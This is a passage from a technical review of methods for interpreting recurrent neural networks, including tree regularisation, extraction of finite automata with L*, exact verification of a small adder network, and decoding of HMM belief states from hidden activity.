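| Decision tree alone | 0.851 | 76.2 |
| GRU, 100 units, no penalty | 0.878 | 94.2 |
| GRU, 100 units, λ = 70 | 0.881 | 61.0 |
| GRU, 100 units, λ = 2,000 | 0.834 | 48.2 |
| GRU, 100 units, λ = 5,000 | 0.675 | 26.1 |
| GRU, 5 units, no penalty | 0.880 | 45.4 |

A moderate penalty shortened the paths by a third without reducing accuracy. Wu and colleagues also found that this penalty did better than the usual penalties on large weights at the same path length. But a GRU with only five units and no penalty was about as accurate and had even shorter paths, so for sepsis, using a smaller network would have been the easier way to get a short tree. The results were roughly the same for the speech recordings they tested, but on the HIV data a five-unit GRU did much worse than a large penalised one.

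The published sepsis trees come from the network with λ = 2,000. Its AUC for ventilation was only 0.01 higher than that of logistic regression, which can be interpreted without an imitation tree.

Wu and colleagues showed these trees to a specialist in sepsis. He found it sensible that the ventilation tree used oxygen supply, breathing rate and blood gases. The tree for deaths in hospital was stranger, because it gave high risks to some young patients with no organ failure and low risks to some patients who had it. This led to ideas about variables missing from the data. The team's clinical collaborators on the HIV data confirmed that the main questions in one tree were medically reasonable.

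Nobody asked the clinicians to predict the network's output from a tree, the ability the penalty was meant to improve. Their comments also concern the tree, which is a surrogate for the network. Across all the tasks, the tree and the network agreed on 81% to 93% of test examples. Agreement was lowest for deaths in hospital, so some of the strange predictions may have come from the tree rather than the network. High agreement can also be misleading, because if a network predicts "no" for 90% of patients, a tree that always predicts "no" agrees with it 90% of the time.

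The trees split only on measurements from a single time step, so anything the GRU retains from earlier hours is either missing from the tree or appears only through its link with current measurements. The trees therefore show which measurements the network uses better than they show how it uses a sequence.

One small tree may also be too simple to cover all of a hospital's patients. In *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019) let experts divide the inputs into regions, such as surgical and non-surgical patients, and penalised the network separately in each. They argue that doctors already apply different rules to different groups of patients.

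### A GRU that corrects an HMM

Wu and colleagues also combined the penalty with a hybrid, the GRU-HMM. The HMM predicts the outcome from its belief state, and the GRU learns to correct the HMM's errors. The penalty applies only to the GRU's output, so a path length of zero means the HMM predicts the outcome alone.

They report that the hybrid did around 1% better than a GRU or HMM with roughly the same number of parameters. This matches the results on the artificial data, where a hybrid with 631 parameters had an AUC of 0.958 and a GRU with 560 had 0.950. Results were mixed on the HIV data, which they leave out of that comparison. A hybrid with about 7,600 parameters did better than a GRU with about 8,000 at predicting whether treatment would succeed (0.795 to 0.699), but worse at predicting death (0.746 to 0.799).

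On sepsis, the hybrid matched the GRU's AUC of 0.88 for ventilation with a path length of 28, compared with about 60 for the GRU alone. This comparison favours the hybrid because it leaves out the HMM, which a person would also have to follow to work through the hybrid's prediction by hand. When Wu and colleagues fitted trees to a 50-state HMM by itself, the path length was 66.

The split shows how much the GRU contributes, which the 2016 papers did not measure. When the penalty was high enough to suppress the GRU's output, the AUC for ventilation was 0.826, so the GRU's correction added about 0.055. Wu and colleagues did not test whether people found the hybrid easier to follow.

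### Charging a network for what it remembers

A decision tree describes a network's answers, but psychologists and neuroscientists often want to know what an animal remembers and how each experience changes that memory. They usually write a small model by hand and fit it to the animal's choices. In *Cognitive Model Discovery via Disentangled RNNs* (2023), Miller, Eckstein and colleagues trained a recurrent network to find such a model.

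Their network has five memory variables, and each has its own small network to update it. In an ordinary GRU one large matrix mixes all the units, so nobody can study the update of one unit separately. Every connection into an update, and every variable carried to the next step, also passes through a bottleneck that adds random noise. A bottleneck multiplies a value $z$ by a learned number $m$ and adds noise with a learned variance $v$. Its cost is

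$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big((mz)^2 + v - 1 - \ln v\big)$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the output's distribution is from standard random noise. If $m = 0$ and $v = 1$, the output is pure noise, so no information passes and the penalty is zero. If $m = 1$ and $v = 0.01$, a value of 1 passes almost unchanged, and the penalty is about 2.3. Training minimises the prediction error plus $\beta$ times the total penalty, so a bottleneck stays open only if the information improves the predictions enough. A researcher can then list the open bottlenecks to see what the network stores and what affects each variable.

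Miller and colleagues tested this on artificial agents whose rules they knew. On each trial, an agent chose left or right and might receive a reward, with chances that drifted over time. One agent kept a running average of the rewards from each side. The network trained on this agent opened two of its five variables, one that changed only after left choices and one that changed only after right choices. The other agent kept one average of all recent rewards and used it to adjust a preference for left or right. The network again opened two variables. One depended only on reward, and the other depended on the choice, the reward and the first variable, as in the agent.

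These tests are stronger evidence than a plausible tree, because they had a right answer that the network could have missed. They used 500,000 choices from each agent, and Miller and colleagues expect the method to need large data sets.

They then trained networks on the choices of 20 rats in the same task. Researchers had already built a model of these rats by hand, which combined a fast tendency to seek reward, a slower habit of repeating choices and a very slow "gambler's fallacy". With $\beta$ at 0.003, the networks predicted unseen choices about as well as this model. With $\beta$ at 0.001, they predicted them slightly better than the model and about as well as an LSTM.

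Miller and colleagues showed what the networks had learned for one rat. At a $\beta$ of 0.03, a single variable mixed reward-seeking with repetition. At 0.01, a second, slower variable for repetition appeared. At 0.003, a third, very slow variable changed how the other two were updated. The slow part of the hand-built model, by contrast, only influences the choice directly. The published examples do not include the setting that matched the LSTM, so they do not show how readable the most accurate networks are.

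Miller and colleagues call interpretability "ultimately subjective" and did not test it on other people. They also warn that the network's simple hypothesis about the rat may not match how its brain works. Researchers could test such a hypothesis by looking for neural activity that follows one of the network's variables over time, or by suppressing that activity and seeing whether the rat's behaviour changes as the network predicts.

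### Networks with one to four units

Using very few units also limits a network's memory. Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) found in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* that networks with one to four units often predicted the choices of animals and humans better than classical models of learning did.

The memory of a one-unit network is a single number, so its updates can be plotted in full. In a task with two choices and a possible reward, there are four kinds of trial: left or right, rewarded or not. Four curves, each plotting the unit's new value against its old one, therefore describe the update completely. A classical rule that moves a value 30% of the way towards the latest reward gives straight lines. If a trained network's curve bends, the effect of the same reward depends on how strong the preference already was in a way the classical rule does not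 allow.

With two units, the curves become a plane of arrows for each kind of trial, and with four units no single drawing shows everything. Making the network small also does not guarantee that each unit represents a separate variable, since one quantity can still be spread across two units. The bottlenecks address that problem but add settings to choose. Miller and colleagues, who introduced them, note that nobody had yet compared the two methods on the same data.

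The better fit supports the networks as models of behaviour, but it does not show that two people would infer the same strategy from the curves. The tasks were also much simpler than predicting text.

### HMMs that steer language models

Researchers have also gone back to HMMs, pairing them with large language models for a different purpose. A language model gives the probability of the next word, but it cannot efficiently compute the probability that a required word will appear later in the sentence, because that means summing over a huge number of possible continuations. An HMM can compute this probability efficiently and exactly, because later words depend on earlier ones only through the current state.

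In 2023, Honghua Zhang and others used this in *Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation*. They generated text with a language model, fitted an HMM to it and used both models to choose each word:

$$P(\text{word} \mid \text{text}, \text{requirement}) \propto P_{\text{LM}}(\text{word} \mid \text{text}) \times P_{\text{HMM}}(\text{requirement} \mid \text{text}, \text{word})$$

For example, the language model might give "park" a probability of 0.6 and "ball" 0.2. If the HMM estimates that the required word will follow with probability 0.1 after "park" and 0.6 after "ball", the products are 0.06 and 0.12, so "ball" becomes twice as likely as "park".

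This helps people control the language model's output, but not understand the model. The HMM imitates the text that the language model produces without using the model's internal activations, and the method works without anyone naming the HMM's states. Tests of such systems measure whether the text meets the requirement and reads well, not whether anyone understands the model better.

The states would also be hard to interpret because they depend on the particular fit. Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2025), in *Optimizing Hidden Markov Language Models*, report that training an HMM on unlabelled text tends to stop at poor solutions, and that this gets worse as the number of states grows. Two HMMs fitted to the same language model could steer it equally well but divide the text into different states.

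## Replacing a recurrent network with a state machine

Researchers extract a finite automaton from a recurrent network to replace the network with a machine that gives the same answer to any string by rules a person can read. HMMs that steer language models, by contrast, leave those models in place. A table gives the automaton's next state for each current state and symbol. Each state has an answer, such as "accept" or "reject", and the automaton's answer to a string is the answer of the state where it ends.

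Barez and colleagues compare the extraction work that Giles, Omlin and others published in 1992 and 1996 to recent searches for circuits, the connected parts of a language model that carry out one task.

### Dividing the hidden states into regions

Omlin and Giles found that the hidden states of their trained networks gathered in small areas. They assumed that a small change in one hidden state leads to only a small change in the next, so a whole area could count as one state of the machine. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) describe the procedure in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, and an extended version of that paper adds the final merging step:

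1. Divide the space of hidden states into regions.
2. Start from the network's initial hidden state, feed in each possible symbol, and record the region where the new hidden state falls.
3. Repeat this from every new region, using the first hidden state that reached it, until no new regions appear.
4. Label each region with the network's answer there, then merge regions that no continuation can tell apart.

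A network that tracks whether it has seen an odd number of ones can be built with two hidden units, $a$ and $b$:

$$a_t = \tanh(2(a_{t-1}-b_{t-1}) + 4x_t - 2)$$

$$b_t = \tanh(2(a_{t-1}-b_{t-1}) + 4x_t - 6)$$

The input $x_t$ is 0 or 1. Both units start at −1, and the network outputs "odd" when $a-b$ is above 1. Splitting each unit's range at zero gives four regions, and the network visits three of them.

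| Region | Typical hidden state | Answer | After a 0 | After a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | (−0.96, −1.00) | Even | Low | Middle |
| Middle | (0.96, −0.96) | Odd | Middle | High |
| High | (1.00, 0.95) | Even | Low | Middle |

The string 101 takes the network from Low to Middle, keeps it there, and then takes it to High, so the answer is "even". Low and High have the same answer and the same next regions, so they can be merged. This leaves two states, "even" and "odd", where a 1 switches between them and a 0 changes nothing. The merged machine gives the same answers as the network, but it no longer shows that the network represents "even" in two ways.

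Too coarse a division gives a wrong machine. If we split only the range of $a$, Middle and High form one region, and the first hidden state to reach it has the output "odd". Both symbols lead from that region back to itself, so the machine always outputs "odd" after the first 1. The procedure would not reveal that this is wrong for the string 11.

Finer divisions avoid this mistake but produce far more regions. Cutting the range of each of $d$ units into $q$ intervals gives $q^d$ regions. Omlin and Giles used networks with 8 hidden values, so two intervals each would give 256 regions. With 50 units, the number is about a quadrillion. Weiss and colleagues tried two intervals per unit on their larger networks and could not extract a complete machine within 1,000 seconds. The partial machines often had more than 60,000 states but covered almost no strings of 1,000 symbols.

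K-means clustering gives far fewer regions, but researchers usually have to try several numbers of clusters and keep the machine that agrees best with the network.

### Asking the network about chosen strings

Weiss and colleagues avoided a fixed division by using L\*, a learning algorithm Angluin published in 1987. L\* needs a teacher that can give the answer for any string and check whether a proposed machine is correct. If the machine is incorrect, the teacher must supply a counterexample, a string the machine gets wrong. In their method, the trained network is the teacher.

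For the odd-ones network, L\* can propose the right machine after querying five strings: the empty string, 0, 1, 10 and 11. The empty string and 1 get different answers, so they must lead to different states. L\* provisionally assigns 0 and 11 to the same state as the empty string, and 10 to the same state as 1, because their answers match. In a harder language, two strings that get the same answer may get different answers once the same continuation is added to both. L\* then needs a counterexample to find the missing state.

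Running the network answers the first kind of question directly, but nobody can compare the network with a machine on every possible string. Weiss and colleagues instead compare the machine with a division of the hidden states that starts as a single region. If two strings lead to the same region but to different states of the machine, there must be a continuation after which the machine accepts one string and rejects the other, while the division treats them alike. The researchers run both strings with that continuation through the network. If the network's result for either string differs from the machine's, that string is a counterexample. If both results match, the region is too coarse and they split it.

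For the odd-ones network, the empty string and 1 both fall in the single starting region. The network and the machine both classify the empty string as "even" and 1 as "odd", so the region has to be split.

Every counterexample is a real disagreement between the network and the machine, and every state in the machine exists because some string required it. The first split is rougher, but each later split adds only one region, however many units the network has. In 36 of 54 experiments on randomly generated languages, the method recovered exactly the language the network had been trained on, with a limit of 30 seconds per network.

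### Errors behind a perfect test score

Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM to recognise simple email addresses. It classified all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings correctly. Within seconds, their method found strings that the LSTM wrongly accepted, including "25.net", which has no @ sign. A version of L\* that looked for counterexamples by random sampling found none of these errors in 400 seconds. The test strings came from the same process as the training strings, so they were unlikely to include kinds of string missing from the training set.

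The method did not produce a usable machine for this network. After about three minutes, L\* proposed one with 134 states, but its accuracy on the training strings was close to chance. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could represent what the LSTM had learned. The extraction was still useful because it found specific errors that anyone could confirm by running the network.

They also trained a GRU on about 44,600 strings of letters and balanced parentheses. With each new counterexample, L\* built a machine that could handle one more level of nesting. The machine reached a depth of eight and agreed with the GRU on 99.98% of the training strings, compared with a depth of two and 87% agreement using random sampling. Near the end, the method found an unbalanced string that the GRU accepted.

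This language also shows why the number of states can grow without limit. A machine needs an extra state for every level of nesting it can track, so no finite automaton handles all depths. Some recurrent networks can count, and their behaviour may not fit any automaton of reasonable size. Yellin and Weiss later used the sequence of machines for increasing depths to infer a grammar that covers every depth.

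### Machines with probabilities

A network that judges film reviews outputs a probability, and its vocabulary may exceed 20,000 words. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2019) found in *Towards Interpreting Recurrent Neural Networks through Probabilistic Abstraction* that the query method ran out of time on such networks. They instead extracted probabilistic automata, in which each move between states has a probability.

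They clustered the hidden states with k-means and wrote each training review as the sequence of clusters it passed through, followed by its label. They then arranged the sequences in a tree and counted how often each branch occurred. If 80 sequences start with cluster A and 50 of them stay in A at the next step, that step has a probability of 0.625. Finally, they merged points in the tree that shared the latest cluster and had similar probabilities for everything that could follow.

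The state machine predicts a label by following a review's clusters to a state and calculating the chance of reaching each label from there. One review of nine words, with common words removed, led to a state with an 85% chance of "positive".

On film reviews, the automata gave the same answer as 512-unit networks 86% to 95% of the time. The size of the automata depended heavily on the number of clusters. For a GRU trained on IMDB reviews, the automaton grew from 5 states with two clusters to 1,505 with ten. For another set of reviews, the same increase in clusters produced growth from 5 states to 48.

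These automata cannot replace the network, because they take as input the clusters that the network produces, not the words. This also makes high agreement with the network easier to reach, since the network's answer depends only on its last hidden state, and the last cluster indicates roughly where that state is. Dong and colleagues intend the automaton as an aid to interpretation, not as a predictor in its own right. They also used it to detect reviews altered to fool the network, on the idea that the automaton's output for such a review would be close to undecided. The AUC was about 0.85 on one dataset and 0.93 on IMDB.

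In *Weighted Automata Extraction and Explanation of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built state machines that take the words themselves as input. They clustered the probabilities an LSTM gave after each word and made each cluster a state, so a state has a plain meaning, such as "probably toxic". Each word has its own table of probabilities for moving between states, and multiplying the tables for the words in a sentence gives the machine's prediction.

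Building the machine is difficult because most words are rare. Wei and colleagues estimate that about half the words in their set of news headlines occur no more than twice. The machine for headlines has 40 states (the one for toxic comments has 20), so the data contain no transition for most combinations of word and state. The table shows the machine's agreement with the LSTM under different ways of filling these gaps.

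| Rule for missing transitions | News headlines, seven topics | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them at zero | 26% | 57% |
| Treat every next state as equally likely | 60% | 86% |
| Estimate from similar states | 80% | 91% |
| The same, with further adjustments | 84% | 94% |

The further adjustments were a fixed chance of staying in the current state and extra sentences made by replacing words with synonyms or blanking them out. Every row used the same kind of states, so much of the agreement comes from well-chosen guesses about unobserved transitions. The machine is also harder to read than one might expect from its 40 states, because its tables hold over 32 million probabilities, with 1,600 possible moves for each of about 20,000 words.

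Probabilistic automata can be converted into equivalent HMMs and back, as Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020) note in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*. Such automata are therefore closely related to the HMM that Krakovna and Doshi-Velez fitted to the states of an LSTM.

### From a machine to a Python program

The table for the odd-ones machine can be shortened to a formula in which the new state is the exclusive-or of the old state and the symbol. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated this kind of step in a system called MIPS. It takes a recurrent network trained on a task and turns it into a finite state machine, using an integer autoencoder to recode the hidden states as whole numbers. It then searches for a Boolean or integer formula that fits the machine and writes the result as Python code.

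Michaud and colleagues tested MIPS on 62 algorithmic tasks that a recurrent network can learn, and it solved 32. GPT-4 solved 30, but missed 13 that MIPS solved. The comparison with GPT-4 is now out of date. The more lasting result is that MIPS failed on the remaining 30 tasks, so a network's success at a task does not guarantee that its method can be extracted. When MIPS succeeds, it produces a short program, which a person can read and check much more easily than the network's weights.

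### Whether a machine and a network always agree

If a machine and a network agree on 1,000 random strings, their true rate of disagreement on such strings is probably below about 0.3%. This is little evidence about how often they agree on other kinds of string. As with Wu and colleagues' decision trees, a machine can also score well by always giving the most common answer, since almost every random string of letters and parentheses is unbalanced.

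Marzouk and de la Higuera proved that no algorithm can decide in general whether a recurrent language model with ReLU units and unlimited numerical precision is equivalent to an automaton. Such a network can simulate any computer program. They took a one-state automaton that, at each step, either writes the letter "a" or stops, each with probability ½, so a string of $n$ letters has probability $1/2^{n+1}$. They then built a network that simulates a program and gives the same probabilities as the automaton unless the program finishes running. Deciding whether the two are equivalent would therefore mean deciding whether the program ever finishes, which no algorithm can do for every program.

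An approximate version of the question can be answered if each model's probabilities for all strings add up to one. To find out whether any string's probabilities differ by more than 0.01, one can list strings until they account for at least 99% of the total probability in each model. No remaining string can then have a probability above 0.01 in either model, so none can differ by more than that. However, the list may be extremely long. The question is still NP-hard when restricted to strings up to a given length, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently. Marzouk and de la Higuera argue that this also applies to LSTMs, GRUs and networks with limited precision.

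A recurrent network on a real computer has limited precision, so it has a finite number of hidden states and is technically already a finite automaton. With 100 units of 32 bits each, it could have up to $2^{3200}$ states, far too many to list. These results concern the hardest cases, though, and a particular small network may be much easier to check.

### An adder that is correct at any length

Such a check is possible for some networks that add binary numbers. In *Exact Solutions and Topological Phase Transitions to Boolean Logic in Minimal RNNs*, Anselmi (2026) trained networks with two tanh units to read one bit of each number at a time, starting from the right. At each step the network must output a bit of the sum and remember whether to carry a 1.

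Ordinary training keeps rewarding a network for greater confidence, even when its answers are already right. Anselmi's loss function applies no penalty when the correct bit has a probability between 0.90 and 0.98, and it penalises probabilities above that range. On all 256 sums of numbers with up to four bits, the loss fell to zero after 8,717 passes through the data. Anselmi then simplified the weights by hand. In the simplified network, everything that affects later steps is contained in one number, $Z$:

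$$h_1 = \tanh(0.25S + Z - 0.7), \qquad h_2 = \tanh(-2.25S - 8.75Z + 3.5)$$

$$Z' = -0.4h_1 - 0.25h_2$$

Here $S$ is the sum of the two input bits, and $Z'$ is the value of $Z$ for the next step. The network outputs a 1 if $4h_1 + h_2 + 1$ is positive and a 0 otherwise.

Values of $Z$ from −0.058 to 0.015 represent no carry, and values from 0.210 to 0.283 represent a carry. Omlin and Giles's procedure would test one hidden state from each region. Anselmi calculated the full range of $Z'$ for every starting value in each interval.

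| Carry before | Sum of input bits | Range of $Z'$ | Carry after | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0 | −0.012 to 0.006 | No | 0 |
| No | 1 | −0.049 to −0.038 | No | 1 |
| No | 2 | 0.215 to 0.276 | Yes | 0 |
| Yes | 0 | −0.051 to −0.035 | No | 1 |
| Yes | 1 | 0.226 to 0.277 | Yes | 0 |
| Yes | 2 | 0.216 to 0.244 | Yes | 1 |

Every range lies inside the correct interval, and every output is the correct bit. If $Z$ starts in the "no carry" interval, as it does when both units start at zero, it always stays within the two intervals. The network therefore adds numbers of any length without error and matches a machine with one state for "carry" and one for "no carry".

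The ranges also stay at least 0.005 from the ends of the intervals, so the proof still holds under small changes to the weights and small rounding errors. Anselmi concludes that suitable training will inevitably find an exact solution. The proof shows that a whole region of exact solutions exists, which makes finding one more plausible, but it does not show that training will reach that region. With only 16 sums to learn from, training took more than 300,000 passes and needed a modified optimiser. The proof covers only the simplified weights, but the networks with their original trained weights have also passed extensive tests, including all sums of numbers with up to 14 bits.

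The calculation was short because the network's memory could be reduced to a single number and the task needs only two states. Many tasks cannot be done by a finite state machine. For example, ARC's AlgZoo networks, whose task is to find the second-largest number in a list, have to store the sizes of the numbers they have read, which no finite set of states can do exactly.

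## Comparing a network with a probabilistic model whose states are known

Anselmi could check the adder exactly, because the task defines its two states, carry and no carry. Researchers can do something similar for tasks that involve uncertainty by generating the training data from an HMM, so that they know the correct belief state after every sequence. They train a network on the symbols alone and test whether its hidden state encodes that belief state.

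### Finding the belief state with a linear map

One process used for this, called Mess3, has three hidden states and three symbols, a, b and c. At each step it stays in the same state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits the symbol that matches its new state with probability 0.85 and each of the others with probability 0.075.

An observer who starts with equal probabilities and sees an *a* should assign the three states probabilities of 0.85, 0.075 and 0.075. If a *b* follows, these become about 0.36, 0.59 and 0.05. If the *b* came first, the first two probabilities would be swapped, so the observer must track the order of the symbols as well as their counts.

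The three probabilities sum to one, so each belief is a point in a triangle where each corner represents certainty about one state. The points for all possible sequences form a pattern, a fractal in the case of Mess3, that *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) calls the belief-state geometry.

The basic test looks for a matrix $W$ and a constant vector $c$ that turn the hidden state into the belief:

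$$b_t \approx W h_t + c$$

The researcher chooses $W$ and $c$ to minimise the squared error on some sequences and measures the error on others. The usual score is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_t \lVert b_t - (W h_t + c)\rVert^2}{\sum_t \lVert b_t - \bar b\rVert^2}$$

where $\bar b$ is the average belief. A perfect map scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. The map is linear because a more flexible one could work out the belief for itself from any record of the symbols.

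Even a linear map from hidden states to beliefs needs to be compared with one fitted to an untrained network. An untrained network's hidden state also depends on past symbols, through its random weights, so some of the belief will be decodable before any learning. A researcher can also try to decode the beliefs of a different probabilistic model, to see whether the fit is specific to the correct model.

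### Belief-state geometry in recurrent networks

Shai and colleagues began this line of work with transformers in *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024). Pepper found the same pattern in recurrent networks a few weeks later, at a research hackathon. In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025), Riechers, Elliott and Shai trained plain recurrent networks, GRUs and LSTMs, each with four layers of 64 units, to predict the next symbol in eight-symbol sequences. They fitted a linear map to the activity of all four layers.

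On Mess3, the map recovered the fractal in all three designs, with a much lower error than in untrained networks. Riechers and colleagues also compared the angles between pairs of beliefs before and after decoding. For the LSTM, the decoded angles matched the true ones with an $R^2$ of at least 0.99.

This is less surprising than it looks, because Mess3 has as many symbols as states. Its next-symbol probabilities are therefore enough to work out the belief, and any accurate predictor has to produce them. Another of their processes, FRDN, has only two symbols but a belief with three independent numbers, so the next-symbol probabilities give much less information about it. The belief was still decodable, but every *a* resets it, so a network only has to track how many *b*s have come since the last *a*.

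Riechers and colleagues also fitted the final map to all the sequences and scored it on the same ones, using held-out sequences only to choose a setting. Overfitting is unlikely to explain the result, since there were 9,840 Mess3 sequences and only 257 adjustable numbers per state. But training drew about 512 million sequences from only 6,561 possible ones of full length, so the networks were trained on all of them many times. The experiment doesn't show whether the result holds for longer sequences.

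No HMM with a finite number of states can generate the process called Bloch Walk, which makes it an interesting case for anyone hoping to pair a network with an HMM. The mathematics of a single quantum bit can generate it, with beliefs that lie in a disc instead of a triangle. The recurrent networks use only ordinary arithmetic, but their activity mapped closely onto this disc. It mapped much less closely onto the beliefs of a 64-state approximation based on the last three symbols. That approximation is a weak comparison, because after three symbols it is always certain of its state, so its beliefs cannot vary smoothly. Still, a network can represent in two dimensions what an HMM could only approximate with more and more states.

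### Translating states in both directions

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, fitted maps from the network to the ideal model and back. They trained LSTMs on 14 tasks, in episodes of 20 steps. In one task, each episode used a coin with a new, unknown bias, and the network had to give the probability of heads before every toss. The best predictor needs only two counts, one for heads and one for tails. If every bias is equally likely at the start, both counts begin at 1. After heads, tails and heads, they are 3 and 2, so the predictor gives heads a probability of 3/5.

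Ten of the tasks involved predictions like this. In the other four, the network chose repeatedly between two slot machines with unknown payouts. The LSTMs had 32 units for the prediction tasks and 256 for the slot machines, and after training they behaved almost exactly like the ideal agents. To compare the memories, Mikulik and colleagues:

1. gave both agents the same inputs and recorded their states;
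2. reduced the LSTM's state to as many principal components as the ideal agent needs numbers, between two and four;
3. trained a small network on 500 episodes to translate one agent's states into the other's;
4. measured on 500 new episodes how far the translated states were from the real ones, and how much the output changed when they computed it from the translated state.

Translating the LSTM's states into the ideal agent's worked well on both measures. In the opposite direction, the outputs were noticeably wrong on some tasks. Mikulik and colleagues think the LSTM stores more information than the task requires. Heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the same counts, so the ideal agent has one state for both, but they may leave the LSTM in two different states, and a translation can't produce both from one. Their method may also add to the error, because they set the remaining principal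 components to their average values when they placed a translated state in the LSTM, and the output may depend on those components.

On the slot machines, translating the states of an untrained LSTM often worked about as well as translating those of a trained one, so a good score on the state measure does not by itself show that a network has learned. A large random network tends to give each history a distinct state, and a flexible translator can learn which belief each state corresponds to. The share of variation captured by a few components was not a sign of learning either, since it was 93% to 98% before training and 88% to 97% afterwards.

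### Beliefs in networks that predict reward

Predicting the next symbol may require the whole belief, but other tasks need only part of it. Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, trained GRUs to estimate future reward in tasks that other researchers had given to mice. In one task, an odour signals a reward 1.2 to 2.8 seconds later, but on 10% of trials no reward comes. Just after the odour, the correct belief is a 90% probability that a reward is coming. This falls to about 80% after two seconds without a reward, and to zero after 2.8 seconds. The full belief covers 25 states, because the model also tracks elapsed time in steps of 0.2 seconds.

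A linear map from the 50 units of the trained networks explained 67% of the variance in these beliefs on new trials, compared with 41% before training. In a version of the task where the reward always came, the figures were 61% and 38%. Training therefore added information about the beliefs, but the untrained networks reached more than half of the trained networks' score.

Networks with only two units estimated reward about as well as a model that used the exact beliefs, although much less of the belief could be decoded from them. A network can therefore do this task well without the full belief. Similarly, Lambrechts (2022) found in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* that as networks learned to choose actions, their hidden states carried more information about the variables that mattered for the choice and less about the others.

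Hennig and colleagues then tested random networks more carefully, adjusting the scale of the random recurrent weights and training only the output. Some of these networks estimated reward nearly as well as the fully trained ones, and a linear map could recover beliefs from them too. This suggests that an untrained network is a fair control only if its weights have a suitable scale, because a badly scaled one makes the trained network look better than it should.

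The movement of the hidden state separated trained networks from random ones more reliably. Between trials, the correct belief rests at a fixed point. After an odour with no reward, it should return there within about 15 steps. The trained networks took roughly that long, while the best random ones took around 200 steps. The correct belief also takes longer to return after an odour than after a reward. Every trained network showed this difference, but the best random networks showed none on average.

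Even the trained networks matched the belief only over the delays used in training. In another task, rewards were small or large in blocks of five trials, so the correct belief has a separate resting point for each kind of block. The networks also appeared to have two resting points, but if nothing happened for long enough, their activity drifted from either one back to a single point.

Other studies have decoded beliefs from recurrent networks in more complex settings. *Reverse-engineering recurrent neural network solutions to a hierarchical inference task for mice* describes a task with two hidden variables that change at very different speeds. The networks behaved much like ideal Bayesian observers and kept their beliefs about both variables in a two-dimensional part of the hidden state. *Echo of Bayes* reports that the correct beliefs could be closely reconstructed from trained recurrent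 agents in two environments.

### Whether the network uses the belief

None of these scores shows that the decoded belief affects the output. A researcher could test this by shifting the hidden state to change the decoded belief and checking whether the predictions change as Bayes' theorem requires. In Mess3, for example, moving the belief from certainty about the first state to certainty about the second should lower the probability of an a from 0.77 to 0.11. Riechers and colleagues found that the beliefs became easier to decode as the networks' predictions improved, which suggests a connection but does not test it. Mikulik and colleagues came closer to such a test when they placed states in their LSTMs, and the resulting outputs were partly wrong.

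Studies from 2026 that did intervene on recurrent networks had mixed results, though they decoded properties other than belief states. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) examined a recurrent network that solves sudokus, mazes and visual puzzles. By the last step, linear probes could decode features of the solution from the network's states with about 90% accuracy. But removing the directions the probes used had about as little effect as removing random ones. Replacing the whole state had a much larger effect, so the network depended on its state but apparently not on those directions.

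*Reading the Room* (2026) tested a recurrent world model, a network that predicts how an agent's environment will change. It used a probe to find a direction in the hidden state that marks moments when the model is unreliable. Subtracting this direction changed a routing decision in the agent about 81% of the time, compared with 25% for random directions of the same size. The direction therefore affects what the agent does, but it did not cause the unreliability it marks. Even when an intervention succeeds, researchers need to state precisely what the decoded property is supposed to control.

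### Networks that imitate an HMM's output

The networks above all read a sequence and predict something about it, but Torre and colleagues trained networks to produce sequences like those of an HMM. Like ARC's networks, these have ReLU units and no gates, but their input at each step is a vector of random numbers. The network outputs probabilities for three symbols and draws one using the Gumbel-softmax trick. It never reads the HMM's symbols, so it has no evidence for forming a belief about the HMM's state. One might expect its hidden state to act as the HMM's own state, with a stable point for each state and occasional random jumps between them.

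Torre and colleagues used six HMMs.

| HMM | States | Possible moves | Steps in each training sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains | 2, 3, 4 or 5 | To a neighbouring state | 100, 30, 30 and 40 |
| Fully connected | 3 | To any state | 30 |
| Cycle | 4 | Either way round a loop | 40 |

In the chains, one end state nearly always emits symbol 1 and the other symbol 3, while any states in between emit a mixture of the two symbols. In the two-state chain, the chance of switching is 5% per step, so each state lasts 20 steps on average.

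Because both the network and the HMM are random, no single symbol is the right answer at a given step. Torre and colleagues therefore compared whole batches of sequences with the Sinkhorn divergence. This measure matches the network's sequences with the HMM's to keep the total distance small, and it can match one sequence to several others. The divergence is low when the two batches contain a similar mixture of sequences. The researchers used 30,000 sequences from each HMM and made 150 training runs, keeping only those that converged. The networks had 50, 150 or 200 units and received 1, 10, 100 or 200 random numbers per step.

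The researchers compared the networks with hidden Markov models (HMMs) on four measures: the distance between paired sequences, how often each symbol followed each of the others, the overall frequency of each symbol, and how often the output changed. With at least 100 random inputs, the networks came close to the HMMs on these measures. Using more than 150 units helped little, so the researchers analysed networks with 150 units and 100 random inputs.

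The last three measures would miss the important difference between random and regular switching. A state of an HMM has the same chance of ending at every step, so in the two-state chain the most common stay is one step, even though the average is 20. A network that switched regularly about every 20 steps would change its output equally often. Torre and colleagues describe their networks' switching as "quasi-periodic", so it would have been worth comparing the lengths of the stays directly.

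### Loops in place of stable states

These networks settled at a single fixed point when run without noise, but with noise they moved around loops whose radius grew in proportion to the variance of the noise. The hidden state went around a loop in one direction, moving slowly through some regions and quickly between them. Each slow region had its own output probabilities.

The number of slow regions did not always match the number of HMM states. Networks trained on chains of three, four or five states formed no more slow regions than those trained on chains of two. They produced the intermediate probabilities by changing the angle between the loop and the output weights. For the fully connected HMM and the cycle, the networks formed several loops, each joining a pair of slow regions.

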